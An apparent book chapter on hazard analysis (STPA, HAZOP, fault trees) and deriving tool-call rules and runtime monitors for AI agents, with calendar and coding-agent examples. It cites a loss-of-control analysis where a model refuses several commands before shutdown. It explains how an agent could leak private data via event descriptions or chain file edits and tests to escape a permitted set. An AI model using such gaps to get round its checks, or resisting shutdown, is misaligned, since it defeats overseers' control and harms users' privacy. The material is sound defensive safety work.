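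EPRI itself concluded that no single method was adequate for digital systems. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that took part in the research, developed six criteria for judging the methods. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) lists them: a method should describe the plant as a whole, rank its risks, identify failure modes that only digital components have, describe the new interactions these components make possible, show the effects on the whole system, and make the links between digital and other parts visible. STPA and fault trees each did well, but neither met all six. The criteria cover what a method can do and do not measure what share of the hazards it finds.

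Sandia then combined the two methods by inserting unsafe control actions from STPA into fault trees. Williams and Clark tried this on a fictional but realistic system that removes heat from a reactor through two steam generators. The hazard was the loss of both generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets and the combined one had 256.

The combined method's sevenfold increase in cut sets may come from only ten new causes per generator. Both generators must fail, so each cut set could pair one cause from each. Six hardware causes per generator would give 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, and adding ten unsafe control actions per generator would give 16 × 16 = 256. This matches the paper's breakdown, in which 120 cut sets mix hardware failures with unsafe control actions (2 × 6 × 10) and 100 contain only unsafe control actions (10 × 10). Comparisons between methods therefore depend heavily on whether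 they count causes or cut sets.

In 100 of the new cut sets, no hardware breaks. In a second paper, *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, Williams and Clark apply the method to a small laboratory cooling rig. The traditional fault tree suggested that two things had to go wrong before the tank drained, but the combined tree showed that either of two digital components could drain it alone. Sandia was testing its own method in both papers.

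Teikari also describes a study of a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada. Engineers had previously analysed the system with FMEA. Using STPA, an analyst named Song found more hazards, failure modes and causes, but none of the additions was particularly significant.

### Scenarios that other methods missed

According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), STPA's developers, Leveson and Thomas, make the stronger claim that STPA finds more causal scenarios than older methods, especially ones that involve software, and takes less time and fewer resources.

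In several comparisons, STPA found causes that earlier fault trees had missed. Researchers from MIT and the Japanese space agency JAXA applied it to an unmanned vehicle that carries cargo to the International Space Station. According to Teikari, their results included every cause in JAXA's existing fault trees, plus others such as delayed commands and controllers with incorrect information about the vehicle's state. A study of NextGen, the modernisation of US air traffic control, had a similar outcome. The earlier fault trees treated human error as a random event with a probability, while STPA also gave reasons people might make the errors.

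Leveson co-authored the JAXA study, and Teikari noted in 2014 that few applications of STPA had not involved her or her students. STPA also followed another analysis in both cases, so it may have benefited from what people learned about the system during the first one.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later sponsored a broader evaluation, reported in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). Thomas also wrote the thesis on train doors and, with Leveson, the STPA handbook. About 20 experts from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already passed the standard safety process. They then compared their findings with problems that had come up in operation, which neither they nor the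 earlier teams had known about.

Thomas and Van Houdt say that the experts found real flaws that independent teams using the standard methods had missed. However, the evaluation's results are survey answers, not counts of flaws found and missed. More than two thirds of respondents agreed on every question, and all of them thought STPA was better at identifying critical assumptions about people and automation. Most believed it would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but they already knew what those problems were. The exercises were also much smaller than a full certification project.

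The report's appendix contains better evidence, about an aircraft engine control system. Rolls-Royce had designed and analysed the system in the standard way and flown it for two years before applying STPA. The STPA analysis, published in 2014, revealed a single cause that could defeat several safeguards at once, and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Rolls-Royce had to make several late design changes. Other teams later analysed the same system with STPA and, according to Thomas and Van Houdt, consistently found the flaws.

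The FAA approved control systems with the same functions on other aircraft without an STPA analysis. On two occasions, such a system shut down both engines during operation. Thomas and Van Houdt write that this happened exactly as the STPA analysis had predicted, and that the changes made after the second event matched those suggested by the STPA analysis years before. Because the analysis predicted a serious failure before it happened, this case is stronger evidence than a long list of extra findings. However, it comes from one of the method's developers, who chose which cases to include.

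Even if the advocates are right, their evidence only ranks methods against each other. If one list contains everything on another list and ten more hazards, the shorter list is incomplete, but the longer one may be too. A method that finds 70 of 100 hazards is better than one that finds 40, but a permitted action set based on it would have no rules derived from the other 30.

### Three HAZOP reviews and a rival method

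The most detailed figures come from the oil and gas industry. MacGregor's *Results Matter* compares three real HAZOP reviews with a method called Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM). MacGregor is an engineering consultant who advocates PFFM, and the paper concludes that companies should adopt it.

A HAZOP team starts with a deviation, such as high pressure, and looks for causes. In PFFM, an analyst lists causes before the team meets by following the flow through the plant and imagining each component failing or each operator making a mistake. The team then works out the consequences and adds any causes the analyst missed.

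Each HAZOP review had a different team with its own experienced leader, and the companies that commissioned the reviews were satisfied with them. The PFFM analysis used the drawings from the HAZOP reviews, but whoever prepared it did not look at the HAZOP worksheets beforehand.

| Facility | Causes listed by HAZOP | Causes listed by PFFM |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-oil facility | 58 | 93 |
| Natural-gas well | 67 | 119 |
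| Delayed coking unit, which breaks heavy oil down into lighter products | 688 | 1,470 |

The first two rows leave out duplicates, while the third includes them. For the coking unit, MacGregor also removed every cause that appeared in both reviews. This left 95 causes found only with HAZOP and 1,024 found only with PFFM.

Some of the gaps have simple explanations. The team at the heavy-oil facility did not consider fires or the loss of electrical power. MacGregor thinks HAZOP teams tend to assume they have covered a power cut once they have considered the failure of each pump and valve. But a power cut can stop several pumps at once, and the combination may be dangerous even if each failure alone is not. Teams also assumed that hand-operated valves were in the positions shown on the drawings. At the coking unit, the HAZOP review left out some equipment, such as two chemical injection packages.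 The table does not include the 425 causes that PFFM found in the omitted equipment.

At the heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP team found 23 causes in the first section of the plant, compared with 24 for PFFM. In the last section it found two, compared with ten. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or running out of time. The team had the same prompts throughout, so the prompts alone cannot explain the change, and a method's results also depend on who uses it and when.

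HAZOP also found things that PFFM missed. At the first two facilities, where PFFM was only the analyst's preparation, with no team meeting, nearly all of these were things operators or maintenance staff knew, such as where equipment stood and how it was maintained. One HAZOP team also thought of forest fires and hail.

The figures count causes, and a missed cause is not always a missed hazard. The 1,024 causes probably correspond to far fewer hazards. Many different failures can raise the pressure in a tank too high, and a relief valve of the right size protects against all of them. Similarly, a rule that stops the file agent from sending private text to outsiders works whatever made the model attempt it. But a missed cause can also be an action. MacGregor's example of a hazard that designers may overlook is a control valve that sticks open while its bypass is also open. If analysts never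 consider this combination, they have no reason to forbid opening the bypass.

MacGregor also estimates that one review leader's work could leave 32.5 serious problems undetected in a year. The estimate starts with the 6,379 causes in a year of MacGregor's own reviews and assumes that HAZOP misses 51%, that 10% of the missed causes could release hazardous material, and that 10% of these lack adequate safeguards. Both 10% figures are guesses, so the result is only an illustration.

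Accident investigations can also reveal hazards that an analysis missed, without comparing it to another method. MacGregor cites a 2009 paper by Kaszniak on 21 major accidents that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated between 1998 and 2008. The accidents killed 39 people and injured 282. The most frequent shortcoming in the hazard reviews was failing to identify a credible cause. MacGregor says HAZOP was almost universal in the United States, so many of these reviews were probably HAZOPs. Such omissions can be fatal, but this sample can't be used to estimate how common they are because it includes only plants where something went badly wrong.

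### Estimating what both teams missed

Two lists can also give an estimate of how many hazards appear on neither. Suppose team A finds 20 hazards and team B finds 15, with 12 in common. Together they found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 hazards. Team B found 12 of team A's 20, or 60%. If team B is just as good at finding the hazards that team A missed, its 15 hazards are 60% of the total, so the total is 25 and both teams missed two.

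With n₁ and n₂ for the number of hazards each team found, and m for the number in common, the estimated total N is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Biologists use this calculation, known as capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals in a first catch and count how many marked ones turn up in a second. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain after several people independently inspect the same document.

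The figures for the coking unit allow a rough version of this calculation, which MacGregor does not make. PFFM listed 1,470 causes, of which 1,024 were unique to it, so 446 were shared with HAZOP. Adding the 95 causes unique to HAZOP gives it 541 distinct causes. HAZOP's list has more entries than that because it repeats some causes. The estimated total is 541 × 1,470 / 446, or about 1,783. The two reviews together found 1,565, so both would have missed about 218. One operator took part in both reviews, which may have made the lists more alike.

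The formula assumes that the teams are independent, meaning that a hazard one team has found is no easier for the other team to find than any other hazard. Shared blind spots violate this assumption. Suppose the first example had ten more hazards that neither team could have found because both worked from a diagram that omits a component. The true total would be 35, but the estimate would still be 25 because the lists and their overlap would be the same.

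The estimate is also too low if some hazards are harder to find than others. Suppose two teams independently analyse a system with 20 obvious hazards, which each team finds with a probability of 90%, and 20 obscure ones, which each finds with a probability of 10%. On average, each team finds 18 obvious hazards and two obscure ones, and the teams have 16.4 hazards in common. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24, although there are 40. Almost all the shared hazards are obvious ones, so the large overlap doesn't show that the teams were thorough.

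The estimate can also be too high if the two methods tend to find different hazards. HAZOP starts from the intended design and STPA from losses, so their lists may overlap less than those of two equally good teams using one method. The estimate is also less certain when the lists are short. If the two teams had 10 hazards in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 30, and the estimated number missed by both would rise from two to five.

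When one list contains all of the other, the formula always gives zero missing hazards. This applies to the JAXA study, where STPA found everything in the fault trees, and to the walking aid, where HAZOP-UML found everything the workshop had found. For the walking aid, the estimate is 16 × 6 / 6 = 16, exactly the number of hazards on the list, but this is not a good reason to think the list was complete.

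A large estimate of missing hazards is therefore more useful than a small one, because it gives the analysts a good reason to keep looking. An estimate of zero may only mean that both teams overlooked the same hazards. The formula also cannot identify the missing hazards, so engineers cannot use it to add rules to a permitted action set.

### Language models as analysts

Using a second or third team is expensive, and each analysis can be long. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can have 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios. Researchers have begun to use language models to produce such lists, which can take the models only minutes.

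Early results with language models were poor. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite one study in which less than half of the output was correct, another in which about half was, and a third that found the results unreliable without human intervention. At least two of these studies used versions of GPT-4 that are now several generations old, so the error rates are probably out of date. Raeisdanaei and colleagues have an engineer review the model's suggestions, reject the wrong ones and add others. Adding missing entries is harder than rejecting wrong ones, because the engineer has to think of them without help from the list.

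In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, four researchers at Iowa State University apply STPA to a tool they built to carry out STPA with a language model. The controllers in their analysis include the model, the program that checks its output, and the engineer in charge. The hazards include an invented safety standard, a set of instructions that changes between runs, and a manipulated system description that steers the analysis.

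From this analysis the researchers derived eight principles for running the tool, and they added 21 for the content of its analyses, such as covering all four types of UCA and not making up standards. Ordinary code enforces some of these principles. For example, the program lets the tool email a report only if its checks find no errors or the engineer records a reason for overriding them. This is a small permitted action set, with the override as a deliberate exception.

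Human teams can skip combinations of controller, control action and UCA type, and the tool also prevents this. Its program creates an empty slot for every combination, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Thomas's program for the train doors also covered every combination. But here the model itself proposes the losses, hazards and control structure, so the analysis is complete only relative to what it proposed.

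Models vary widely in how many UCAs they produce. Five models analysed the same three systems: an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 UCAs per system and GPT-4o produced 45. The next table shows the results when four models analysed the tool itself, with the same instructions and settings.

| Model | UCAs | Tool-running principles covered, out of 8 |
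|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 8 |

The last column shows how many of the eight principles the analysis touched on. The paper's main test compared two pairs of models by this count. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while the two GPT-4o models covered three. The paper concludes that model capability is the limiting factor and that a capable model can derive the principles from the tool's design.

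This conclusion is weakened because the instructions in this test already contained the eight principles. A model that mentions a principle may have derived it or taken it from the instructions. However, with the same instructions, 13 analyses of the emergency brake produced only one match, which was a false alarm, so the models do not simply repeat the principles everywhere. The weaker pair also covered six of the eight principles when it was given none of them, more than it covered with the full instructions.

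An earlier exploratory run had suggested the opposite, that coverage jumped to its maximum only with the full instructions. The researchers report that they could not reproduce this under fixed settings. After three repeats, they attributed most of the differences between sets of instructions to chance.

The scoring is also a problem, because a program searches each analysis for certain keywords and longer texts have more chances to match. When the researchers described the tool in 490 words instead of 66, without adding any components, coverage by the weaker pair rose from four principles to eight. A language model's scores for the same analyses agreed only moderately with those from the keyword search.

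A separate experiment used 20 requests written to provoke mistakes such as fabricated citations or missing UCA types. The average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 1.03 without instructions to 1.85 with the 21 content principles. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. Specific instructions evidently make the model's writing more careful, but the experiment did not test whether they help it find more of the real hazards.

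Several models could serve as the independent teams that the overlap estimate requires, but two problems make this difficult. The first is recognising when two models describe the same hazard. The tool originally compared labels, and reported total disagreement when models gave the same controller different names. Its replacement compares words, and finds far fewer matches than a method that compares meanings. The gap is 43 to 61 percentage points for most parts of the analysis. In the example with 20 and 15 hazards, recognising only six of the 12 shared ones would double the estimated total from 25 to 50.

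The second problem is that models trained on similar text may well miss many of the same hazards, which would make the estimate too low. Running one model repeatedly does not help either. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 128 UCAs in each of three runs, so it probably left out the same ones each time.

The researchers consider the lack of a comparison with human experts to be the most important gap in their validation. No safety engineers have independently scored the analyses, so nobody knows how many of Claude Sonnet 4's 248 UCAs are valid, or how many valid ones are missing from all four lists.

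## Deriving tool-call rules for a calendar agent

An enforcement point needs rules for which tool calls to refuse, and even a long list of hazards does not provide them. Doshi and colleagues derive such rules for an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts whenever its user edits the calendar. The agent has three tools: list_events returns all events with their details, update_event changes the details of one event, and send_email sends a message to an address. A fixed program could resolve some conflicts, but many have several possible solutions, and an agent could negotiate with the other participants by email.

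### From a medical appointment to two specifications

In the example, which involves no attacker, the user creates an event called "STD treatment appointment" for noon the next day. The agent finds a work meeting with a colleague, Bob, at the same time and offers to move it to 3 pm. The user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues and mentions details of the appointment.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to prevent such cases. They first identify the stakeholders, who are the user and the other people attending the events. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Attendees value timely communication, so another is a delay in hearing about changes. Next they look for behaviour that could lead to these losses, such as private information in an email. Finally, they decide which losses are important enough to address and write requirements:

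- REQ1: Notification emails contain only essential event details (time, location, title and description). They contain no private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- REQ2: Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all other attendees.

This is shorter than the procedure in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. It goes from losses to behaviour without a table of UCAs.

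Doshi and colleagues then refine each requirement into a specification that a program can check:

- SPEC1: All details of an event are private to people who do not attend it. Information derived from other information is at least as private as its source. Users may explicitly confirm privacy labels. Each send_email call must exclude data that are private to the recipient.
- SPEC2: Each update_event call must be directly followed by one send_email to every attendee of the event.

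SPEC1 restricts where information can flow, and SPEC2 restricts the order of calls. Only the user attends the medical appointment, so its title is private to Bob. A sentence such as "moved because of a treatment" derives from that title and is just as private, so SPEC1 forbids the email in the example. The enforcement point can apply this rule with the attendee list and a record of where the email's text came from, without any medical knowledge.

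### Four tiers and the labels they need

Doshi and colleagues sort flows into four tiers. They use "flow" for both movements of data and sequences of tool calls.

| Tier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The enforcement point refuses the flow | Private data go into send_email |
| Mustlist | The flow has to happen | Each attendee gets an email after an update |
| Allowlist | The flow proceeds without a question to the user | The first notification to each attendee after an update |
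| Confirmation | The user decides | An email may include private information |

The tiers are meant to reduce the number of confirmation requests, because people who have to confirm every step soon stop reading the requests. Uncertain flows still go to the user, so the guarantee for those flows depends on the user answering correctly.

Developers can also choose how strict to be. For example, Doshi and colleagues suggest a setting that requires confirmation for email to recipients outside the company but not for internal email. This setting would not help in their own example, because the people who learn about the treatment are coworkers.

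To apply the tiers, the enforcement point needs information on which data are private and which tools can pass them on. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for declaring and calling tools. MCP has only a few optional annotations, and developers are advised to treat them as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to have labels for at least its capabilities (such as "read-only" or "execute"), the confidentiality of its data, and whether its outputs are verified or untrusted. A rule could then block any flow of data marked "private" to a tool marked "external_write". If a personal-data label is "unsure", the enforcement point could prompt the user.

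However, a label that is only "public" or "private" is too coarse for SPEC1, because the details of the work meeting are private to outsiders but Bob has to receive them. The label therefore needs to list the people who may read the data.

Someone also has to write the labels and get them right. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes writing labels and clearances as the main burden of such policies. For tools that run on someone else's servers, its method makes worst-case assumptions about every reply, which makes the agent less useful. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) presents a comparable system that relies on its local tool adapters to accurately declare their effects and the data they accept. Its evaluation does not cover dishonest declarations. Doshi and colleagues think companies can probably trust the labels of their own tools, and suggest trusted vendors or certification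 for the rest. A wrong label gives the enforcement point a false context (condition 5 of the six).

### What a search of bounded traces proves

Doshi and colleagues tested their approach on a formal model written in Alloy, a language based on relational logic. The model describes tools, messages and execution steps, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. Hazards are conditions such as "private_leak", which is true if private data reach an unauthorised tool. The Alloy Analyzer searches for a trace (a sequence of steps) in which such a condition becomes true.

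Without any policy, the analyzer quickly found traces in which private data leaked into an external email. With the policies and steps such as user confirmation in place, it found none. Safe traces remained, including one in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants. This shows that the policies did not prevent leaks simply by blocking every action.

Such a search checks every trace up to a certain length, but it can miss leaks that need a longer one. Doshi and colleagues do not state how long their traces were.

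A bounded search is sometimes enough for traces of any length. If a model has N states, the shortest route to any state visits no state twice, so it takes at most N − 1 steps. A calendar model that records three yes-or-no facts has 2³ = 8 states, so a seven-step search covers every state the model can reach. With 20 such facts, the model has more than a million states. The alternative is the induction used for the train doors, which checks single steps from every safe state. Either way, the result holds only for the number of events and people in the model. Sieker could argue that two trains were enough for his railway, and developers would need a similar argument for calendars.

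The proof also depends on how the model defines a hazard, and it applies only to the model, not to a running agent. At the time of the paper, Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the policy engine that would intercept real tool calls.

### Unsafe calls for the three tools

The tables, tests and rules from here to the end of the proposed permitted set are an original analysis and do not come from Doshi and colleagues. They use three hazards:

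- H-1: Private information is in a place where someone without a right to it can read it.
- H-2: An attendee does not have the correct time and place of an event soon enough to attend it.
- H-3: When an event is due to begin, the calendar is wrong: the event is missing, has moved against the user's wishes or clashes with another.

H-1 and H-2 correspond to the two losses in the example. H-3 covers dangers that Doshi and colleagues mention but give no requirement for, such as moving a high-priority meeting or deleting a critical event. The next table applies the four types of UCA to each tool.

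| Type of UCA | list_events | update_event | send_email |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not make the call | It picks a new time without checking whether that time is free [H-3] | It leaves the conflict in place [H-3] | An attendee gets no notice of the new time [H-2] |
| The agent makes the call | Medical details go to an outside company that runs the model and has no right to them [H-1] | It moves a meeting that must not move [H-3]; it writes the private reason into the event [H-1] | It sends the private reason to colleagues [H-1] |
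| The call comes too early, too late or out of order | It reads the calendar before the user's last edit and works from the old version [H-3] | It moves the meeting before the user has agreed [H-3] | It announces a new time before the update, which then fails [H-2] |
| The call stops too soon or lasts too long | The list breaks off before a clashing event [H-3] | No duration | No duration |

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the same four types to the actions of people who supervise a model. One entry is an engineer shutting down an instance too late, after the model has refused several commands. People control the model in that analysis, but in the calendar table the agent is the controller and its tool calls are the control actions.

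The calendar table contains 11 UCAs. SPEC1 forbids the email with the private reason, and SPEC2 requires the missing notice. Neither rules out the other nine, eight of which concern list_events and update_event. Doshi and colleagues present these two specifications only as examples. If developers permitted everything the two allow, the agent could move any meeting to any time. Inverting the UCAs gives further constraints, such as "the agent must not move a meeting until the user has agreed to the new time". The 11 entries are also only examples, and another analyst would probably find more.

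### Guidewords for two of the tools

The intended steps are "email the new time to each attendee" and "move the meeting to the agreed time". The table applies the 11 guidewords from Guiochet's list.

| Guideword | send_email | update_event |
|---|---|---|
| No | The mail server rejects the message | The calendar rejects the change, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| More | An attendee gets the same notice ten times | Every meeting in a weekly series moves |
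| Less | Only two of five attendees get the message | The meeting becomes shorter |
| As well as | The message also gives the private reason | The calendar service also emails the event's text to all attendees |
| Part of | The message gives the new time but not the new room | The time changes, but the room booking does not |
| Reverse | The message tells attendees that the meeting stays at noon | The meeting moves back after the notices have gone out |
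| Other than | The message goes to another person called Bob | Another event with the same title moves |
| Early | The message arrives in the middle of the night | The meeting moves while the user is still editing the appointment |
| Late | The message arrives after noon, the old starting time | The meeting moves after Bob has set off for it |
| Before | The message goes out before the update, which then fails | The meeting moves before the user has agreed |
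| After | The message gives the time from an earlier update | The meeting moves after the user has withdrawn the request |

Some rows repeat UCAs, and a message in the middle of the night is harmless. The rules also cover some of the other rows. For example, SPEC1 stops the message to the wrong Bob because he is not attending the meeting.

SPEC2 allows the change to the weekly series. It requires one email per attendee after each call, no matter how much the call changes, so an agent that moves 50 meetings and announces the new time for only one has complied.

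The "as well as" row is the most useful. Many calendar services automatically email attendees when an event changes, so on those services update_event also sends messages. Schneider warned that a ban on sending works only if it covers every way to send.

### A private reason in the text of an event

A private reason can therefore reach colleagues without any forbidden email:

1. The agent calls list_events and reads the title of the medical appointment.
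2. It calls update_event on the work meeting, changes the time to 3 pm and writes "moved because of STD treatment" in the description.
3. It calls send_email and tells Bob the new time, with no reason.

Bob can now open the meeting in his own calendar and read the description. SPEC1 classifies the description as private to him because it derives from the appointment. But SPEC1 restricts only send_email calls, and the one email complies. SPEC2 is also satisfied.

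The proposed labels would prevent this if update_event were labeled "external_write" because other people see the result. The rule for private data would then block the call. But the tool's developer might regard the calendar as the user's own and label the tool "read-write", in which case the rule would not block the call.

The private sentence can also spread further, by email. If the calendar has not stored the sentence's label, then when the agent reads the work meeting again in a later session, the sentence looks like an ordinary detail of a meeting that Bob attends, and the agent may copy it into an email. REQ1 even lists the description among the essential details. This leak takes five calls (list, update, email, list, email), so a search of four-step traces would not find it.

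A better rule covers every call that writes something. For a call c, let R(c) be the people who can read what it writes, and D(c) the data that its content may derive from. For each piece of data d, let A(d) be the people with a right to it. Then

c is permitted ⇔ R(c) ⊆ A(d) for every d in D(c)

For an email, R(c) contains the recipients. For an update, it contains the attendees and anyone else with access to the calendar entry. The rule blocks the update above because Bob is in R(c), but only the user has a right to the appointment.

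The attendee list is a second weakness. If update_event can change it, the agent could add Bob to the medical appointment. Under SPEC1, the details would then no longer be private from him, and SPEC2 would require the agent to email him. Each call follows the rules when it is made, but the sequence is hazardous because the first call changes the context of the second. To prevent this, A(d) has to depend on the attendees the user chose, and the agent must not be able to add any.

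### Email after reading the calendar

D(c) is hard to determine with a language model because everything the model has read can influence what it writes, and no program can reliably trace a sentence to the event it came from. The cautious solution is to count everything in the context as a source. After list_events, the context contains the appointment, which only the user has a right to see, so the rule blocks every email to anyone but the user.

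Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative policy that bans send_email after list_events, which has the same form as Schneider's ban on sending after reading a file. But the agent has to read the calendar to find the conflict, so in practice every useful run begins with list_events. If the agent then moves the meeting, SPEC2 requires an email that the ban forbids.

Schneider shows that monitors used together enforce all their policies at once. Here, a run satisfies both rules if and only if the agent never updates an event after reading the calendar. An agent that follows both rules therefore finds the conflict but leaves it unresolved. As with the reactor valve, acting and not acting are both hazardous.

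Applied strictly, the cautious rule also forbids the update itself. The agent moves the meeting because of the appointment, so the new time derives from private data, and Bob can infer that the user has something else at noon. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, notes that such implicit flows make strict information-flow rules hard to enforce. Almost everyone would accept Bob learning that the user is busy, but someone has to make this exception explicitly.

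Doshi and colleagues describe several less restrictive policies. One removes unrelated events from the agent's context before it writes the email, which shrinks D(c) to the work meeting. This works if the removal also covers the agent's own notes on the appointment. Another allows only emails that follow an approved template, so the agent has no free text in which to give a reason. They also mention keyword filters for developers willing to accept some risk, since a filter might catch "STD" but miss "clinic". *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) notes more generally that a guarantee of this kind is relative to the facts available to the check. Whether a text contains personal data depends on its meaning, which only a fallible judge can assess.

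### Why a filter cannot make the agent notify anyone

SPEC2 requires the agent to act, and H-2 can arise when the agent does nothing. If Bob is the only other attendee, the run "update, email" complies with SPEC2, but "update" alone does not, because the agent has not yet emailed Bob. Schneider's monitors cannot enforce such a rule exactly, since the agent may stop at any step. When the agent requests the update, the monitor cannot determine whether an email will follow. If the monitor allows the update, Bob may never be told about it, but if it refuses, it also blocks the run that complies.

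A filter can enforce half of SPEC2. After an update, it can refuse every call except those that send the outstanding emails, so the agent can only continue once it has notified everyone. But the filter can't make the agent send those emails, so if the agent crashes or stops first, Bob is still uninformed.

The filter's response to a forbidden call also matters. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes truncation automata, which end the run, from suppression automata, which drop the forbidden action and let the program continue. If the agent tries to move a second meeting before it has emailed Bob, a truncation automaton ends the run, so Bob never gets the email. A suppression automaton blocks the second move, and the agent can still send the email.

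Adding a deadline does not solve the problem. Schneider discusses a similar duty, that nobody is denied a resource forever. No finite run violates it, because access could always come later, so it is not a safety property. Adding a maximum waiting time makes it one. Likewise, "Bob has an email within ten minutes" fails at an identifiable moment. But a monitor cannot stop time from passing, so it can detect a missed deadline but not prevent it.

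Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study stronger monitors called edit automata, which can insert actions as well as suppress them. They call a monitor sound if every run that takes effect obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey it. They prove that edit automata can be both sound and transparent for every safety property that a simple monitor can enforce, and for some rules that are not safety properties.

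For the calendar agent, an edit automaton could hold the update back until the agent has submitted all the emails, then carry out everything together. If the agent never submits them, the meeting keeps its old time and Bob is not misled. Ray analyses the same pattern with a payment that needs a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold back the payment, but a gate that must decide on each irreversible call before it takes effect cannot enforce the rule, even if it can replace a call with a different one. The drawback of holding back the update is that the agent expects a result from a call that has not happened yet. If it lists the events again, it sees the old time.

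The other way is to have a program send the emails from a template after each update, so the agent cannot omit them. Hong and colleagues describe a similar approach for an airline agent, in which a program displays a fixed summary after a cancellation instead of text from the model.

An enforcement point that only checks calls is enough for the blocklist, the allowlist and confirmation, but the mustlist needs a component that can also issue calls. The mail server may still reject the message, so the program has to check for errors and alert the user.

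### A permitted set for the calendar agent

These changes can be combined into a small permitted action set:

- list_events: The agent sees the details of the meeting that it may have to move. For all other events it sees only the times at which the user is busy.
- update_event: The agent may change the time of one meeting, and not of a series, if the user has agreed and the new time is free. It may not change the text or the attendees.
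- send_email: The agent may not use this tool. After each successful update, a program sends the old and new times to all attendees.

The agent can no longer leak the reason for a change, because it never sees the private title and writes no text that others read. The order of calls also matters less, because the update and the emails are now one operation. The agent can still reveal that the user is busy at noon. Hazards of omission also remain, since the agent may leave a conflict unresolved or an email may not arrive. The argument also depends on the busy times being up to date and the calendar not changing between the check and the update.

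These rules make the agent much less useful. It can no longer negotiate by email, which was a reason for using an agent. An ordinary program could probably find a free slot and ask the user for approval just as well.

### Later work and the case for narrow agents

Hong and colleagues have since implemented symbolic rules, which ordinary code can check, in working test systems. They used three benchmarks (sets of test tasks) covering airline customer service, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant that works with medical records. Such rules could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 requirements they considered in scope. Simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it, were enough for 88 of these. Only five needed rules about order or information flow, like the two in the calendar example.

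They judged some requirements unlikely to be enforceable, including requirements to follow a procedure. For instance, the airline agent is supposed to ask for the user's details before the trip details. Developers could enforce this order by splitting the work between agents that run in sequence, but that means changing the design.

Without the rules in code, the agents violated enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, even though their instructions contained the full policy. With the rules in code, they violated none. The same checks counted violations in the first condition and blocked them in the second, so the second result had to be zero and does not show that the rules were the right ones.

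The effect on usefulness was less predictable. The car assistant's task completion rate rose from 59% to 72%. For the airline agent with GPT-5, it rose from 68% to 70%, which could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that explaining a refusal lets the agent try a safer approach. The users in these experiments were language models, so the results do not come from a deployed system.

The medical assistant also shows that a hazard analysis can produce many more requirements than end up as rules. An automated STPA tool produced 5,138 candidate requirements. To keep the work manageable, the researchers drew a random sample of 205, had a language model merge them into 77, then drew 20 of those and split them into 38. They added 50 that a model had written without STPA. They then removed those out of scope, which left 57, of which 34 were enforceable. The final experiment used 23. Sampling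 is a reasonable way to estimate what share of requirements rules can enforce, but a permitted set based on 23 rules leaves most of the candidates unexamined, and no medical expert reviewed them.

Both papers focus on agents with narrow tasks. Doshi and colleagues argue that the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes it hard to state precise safety requirements, whereas a narrow agent is easier to secure and can still be valuable to a company. Hong and colleagues found some support for this in a review of 80 safety and security benchmarks. Five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents included verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, but none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did.

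A narrow domain evidently makes such rules possible, but most developers of narrow benchmarks had not written any. Having few tools is also not enough by itself. The calendar agent has only three, but send_email accepts any text for any address, which causes most of the difficulties with SPEC1. Hong and colleagues class agents that can run arbitrary commands as general-purpose, and they consider a comprehensive set of rules far harder to write for such agents.

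## A coding agent whose actions and contexts cannot all be listed

A coding agent may have no more tools than the calendar agent, but if it can read files, edit them and run commands, it can write, test and deploy software. Much of the difficulty with the calendar agent came from send_email, which accepts any text. The coding agent's command tool raises the same problem because it can run any program.

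### One entry for every program

Analysts can tell roughly what update_event will do from its name, but "run a command" could mean listing a folder, installing software, copying a file to another computer or deleting a database. When they look for UCAs, they therefore have to put every hazard of every system that the computer can reach in the same cell of the table.

Reading the text of a command helps somewhat, since its effect depends partly on its arguments. A deletion command can remove one temporary file or the contents of a disk, depending on the path. But 95 printable characters can form 95⁴⁰, or about 10⁷⁹, different texts of 40 characters. Most of them are meaningless, but no team could review the rest.

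An action's effect also depends on files that the agent changed earlier. Suppose a permitted set has only two entries, "edit a file in the project" and "run the project's tests". Tests are programs stored in the project's files, so the agent can write any program into a test file and then run it. Together, the two entries permit everything that "run a command" would, even though each looks harmless on its own.

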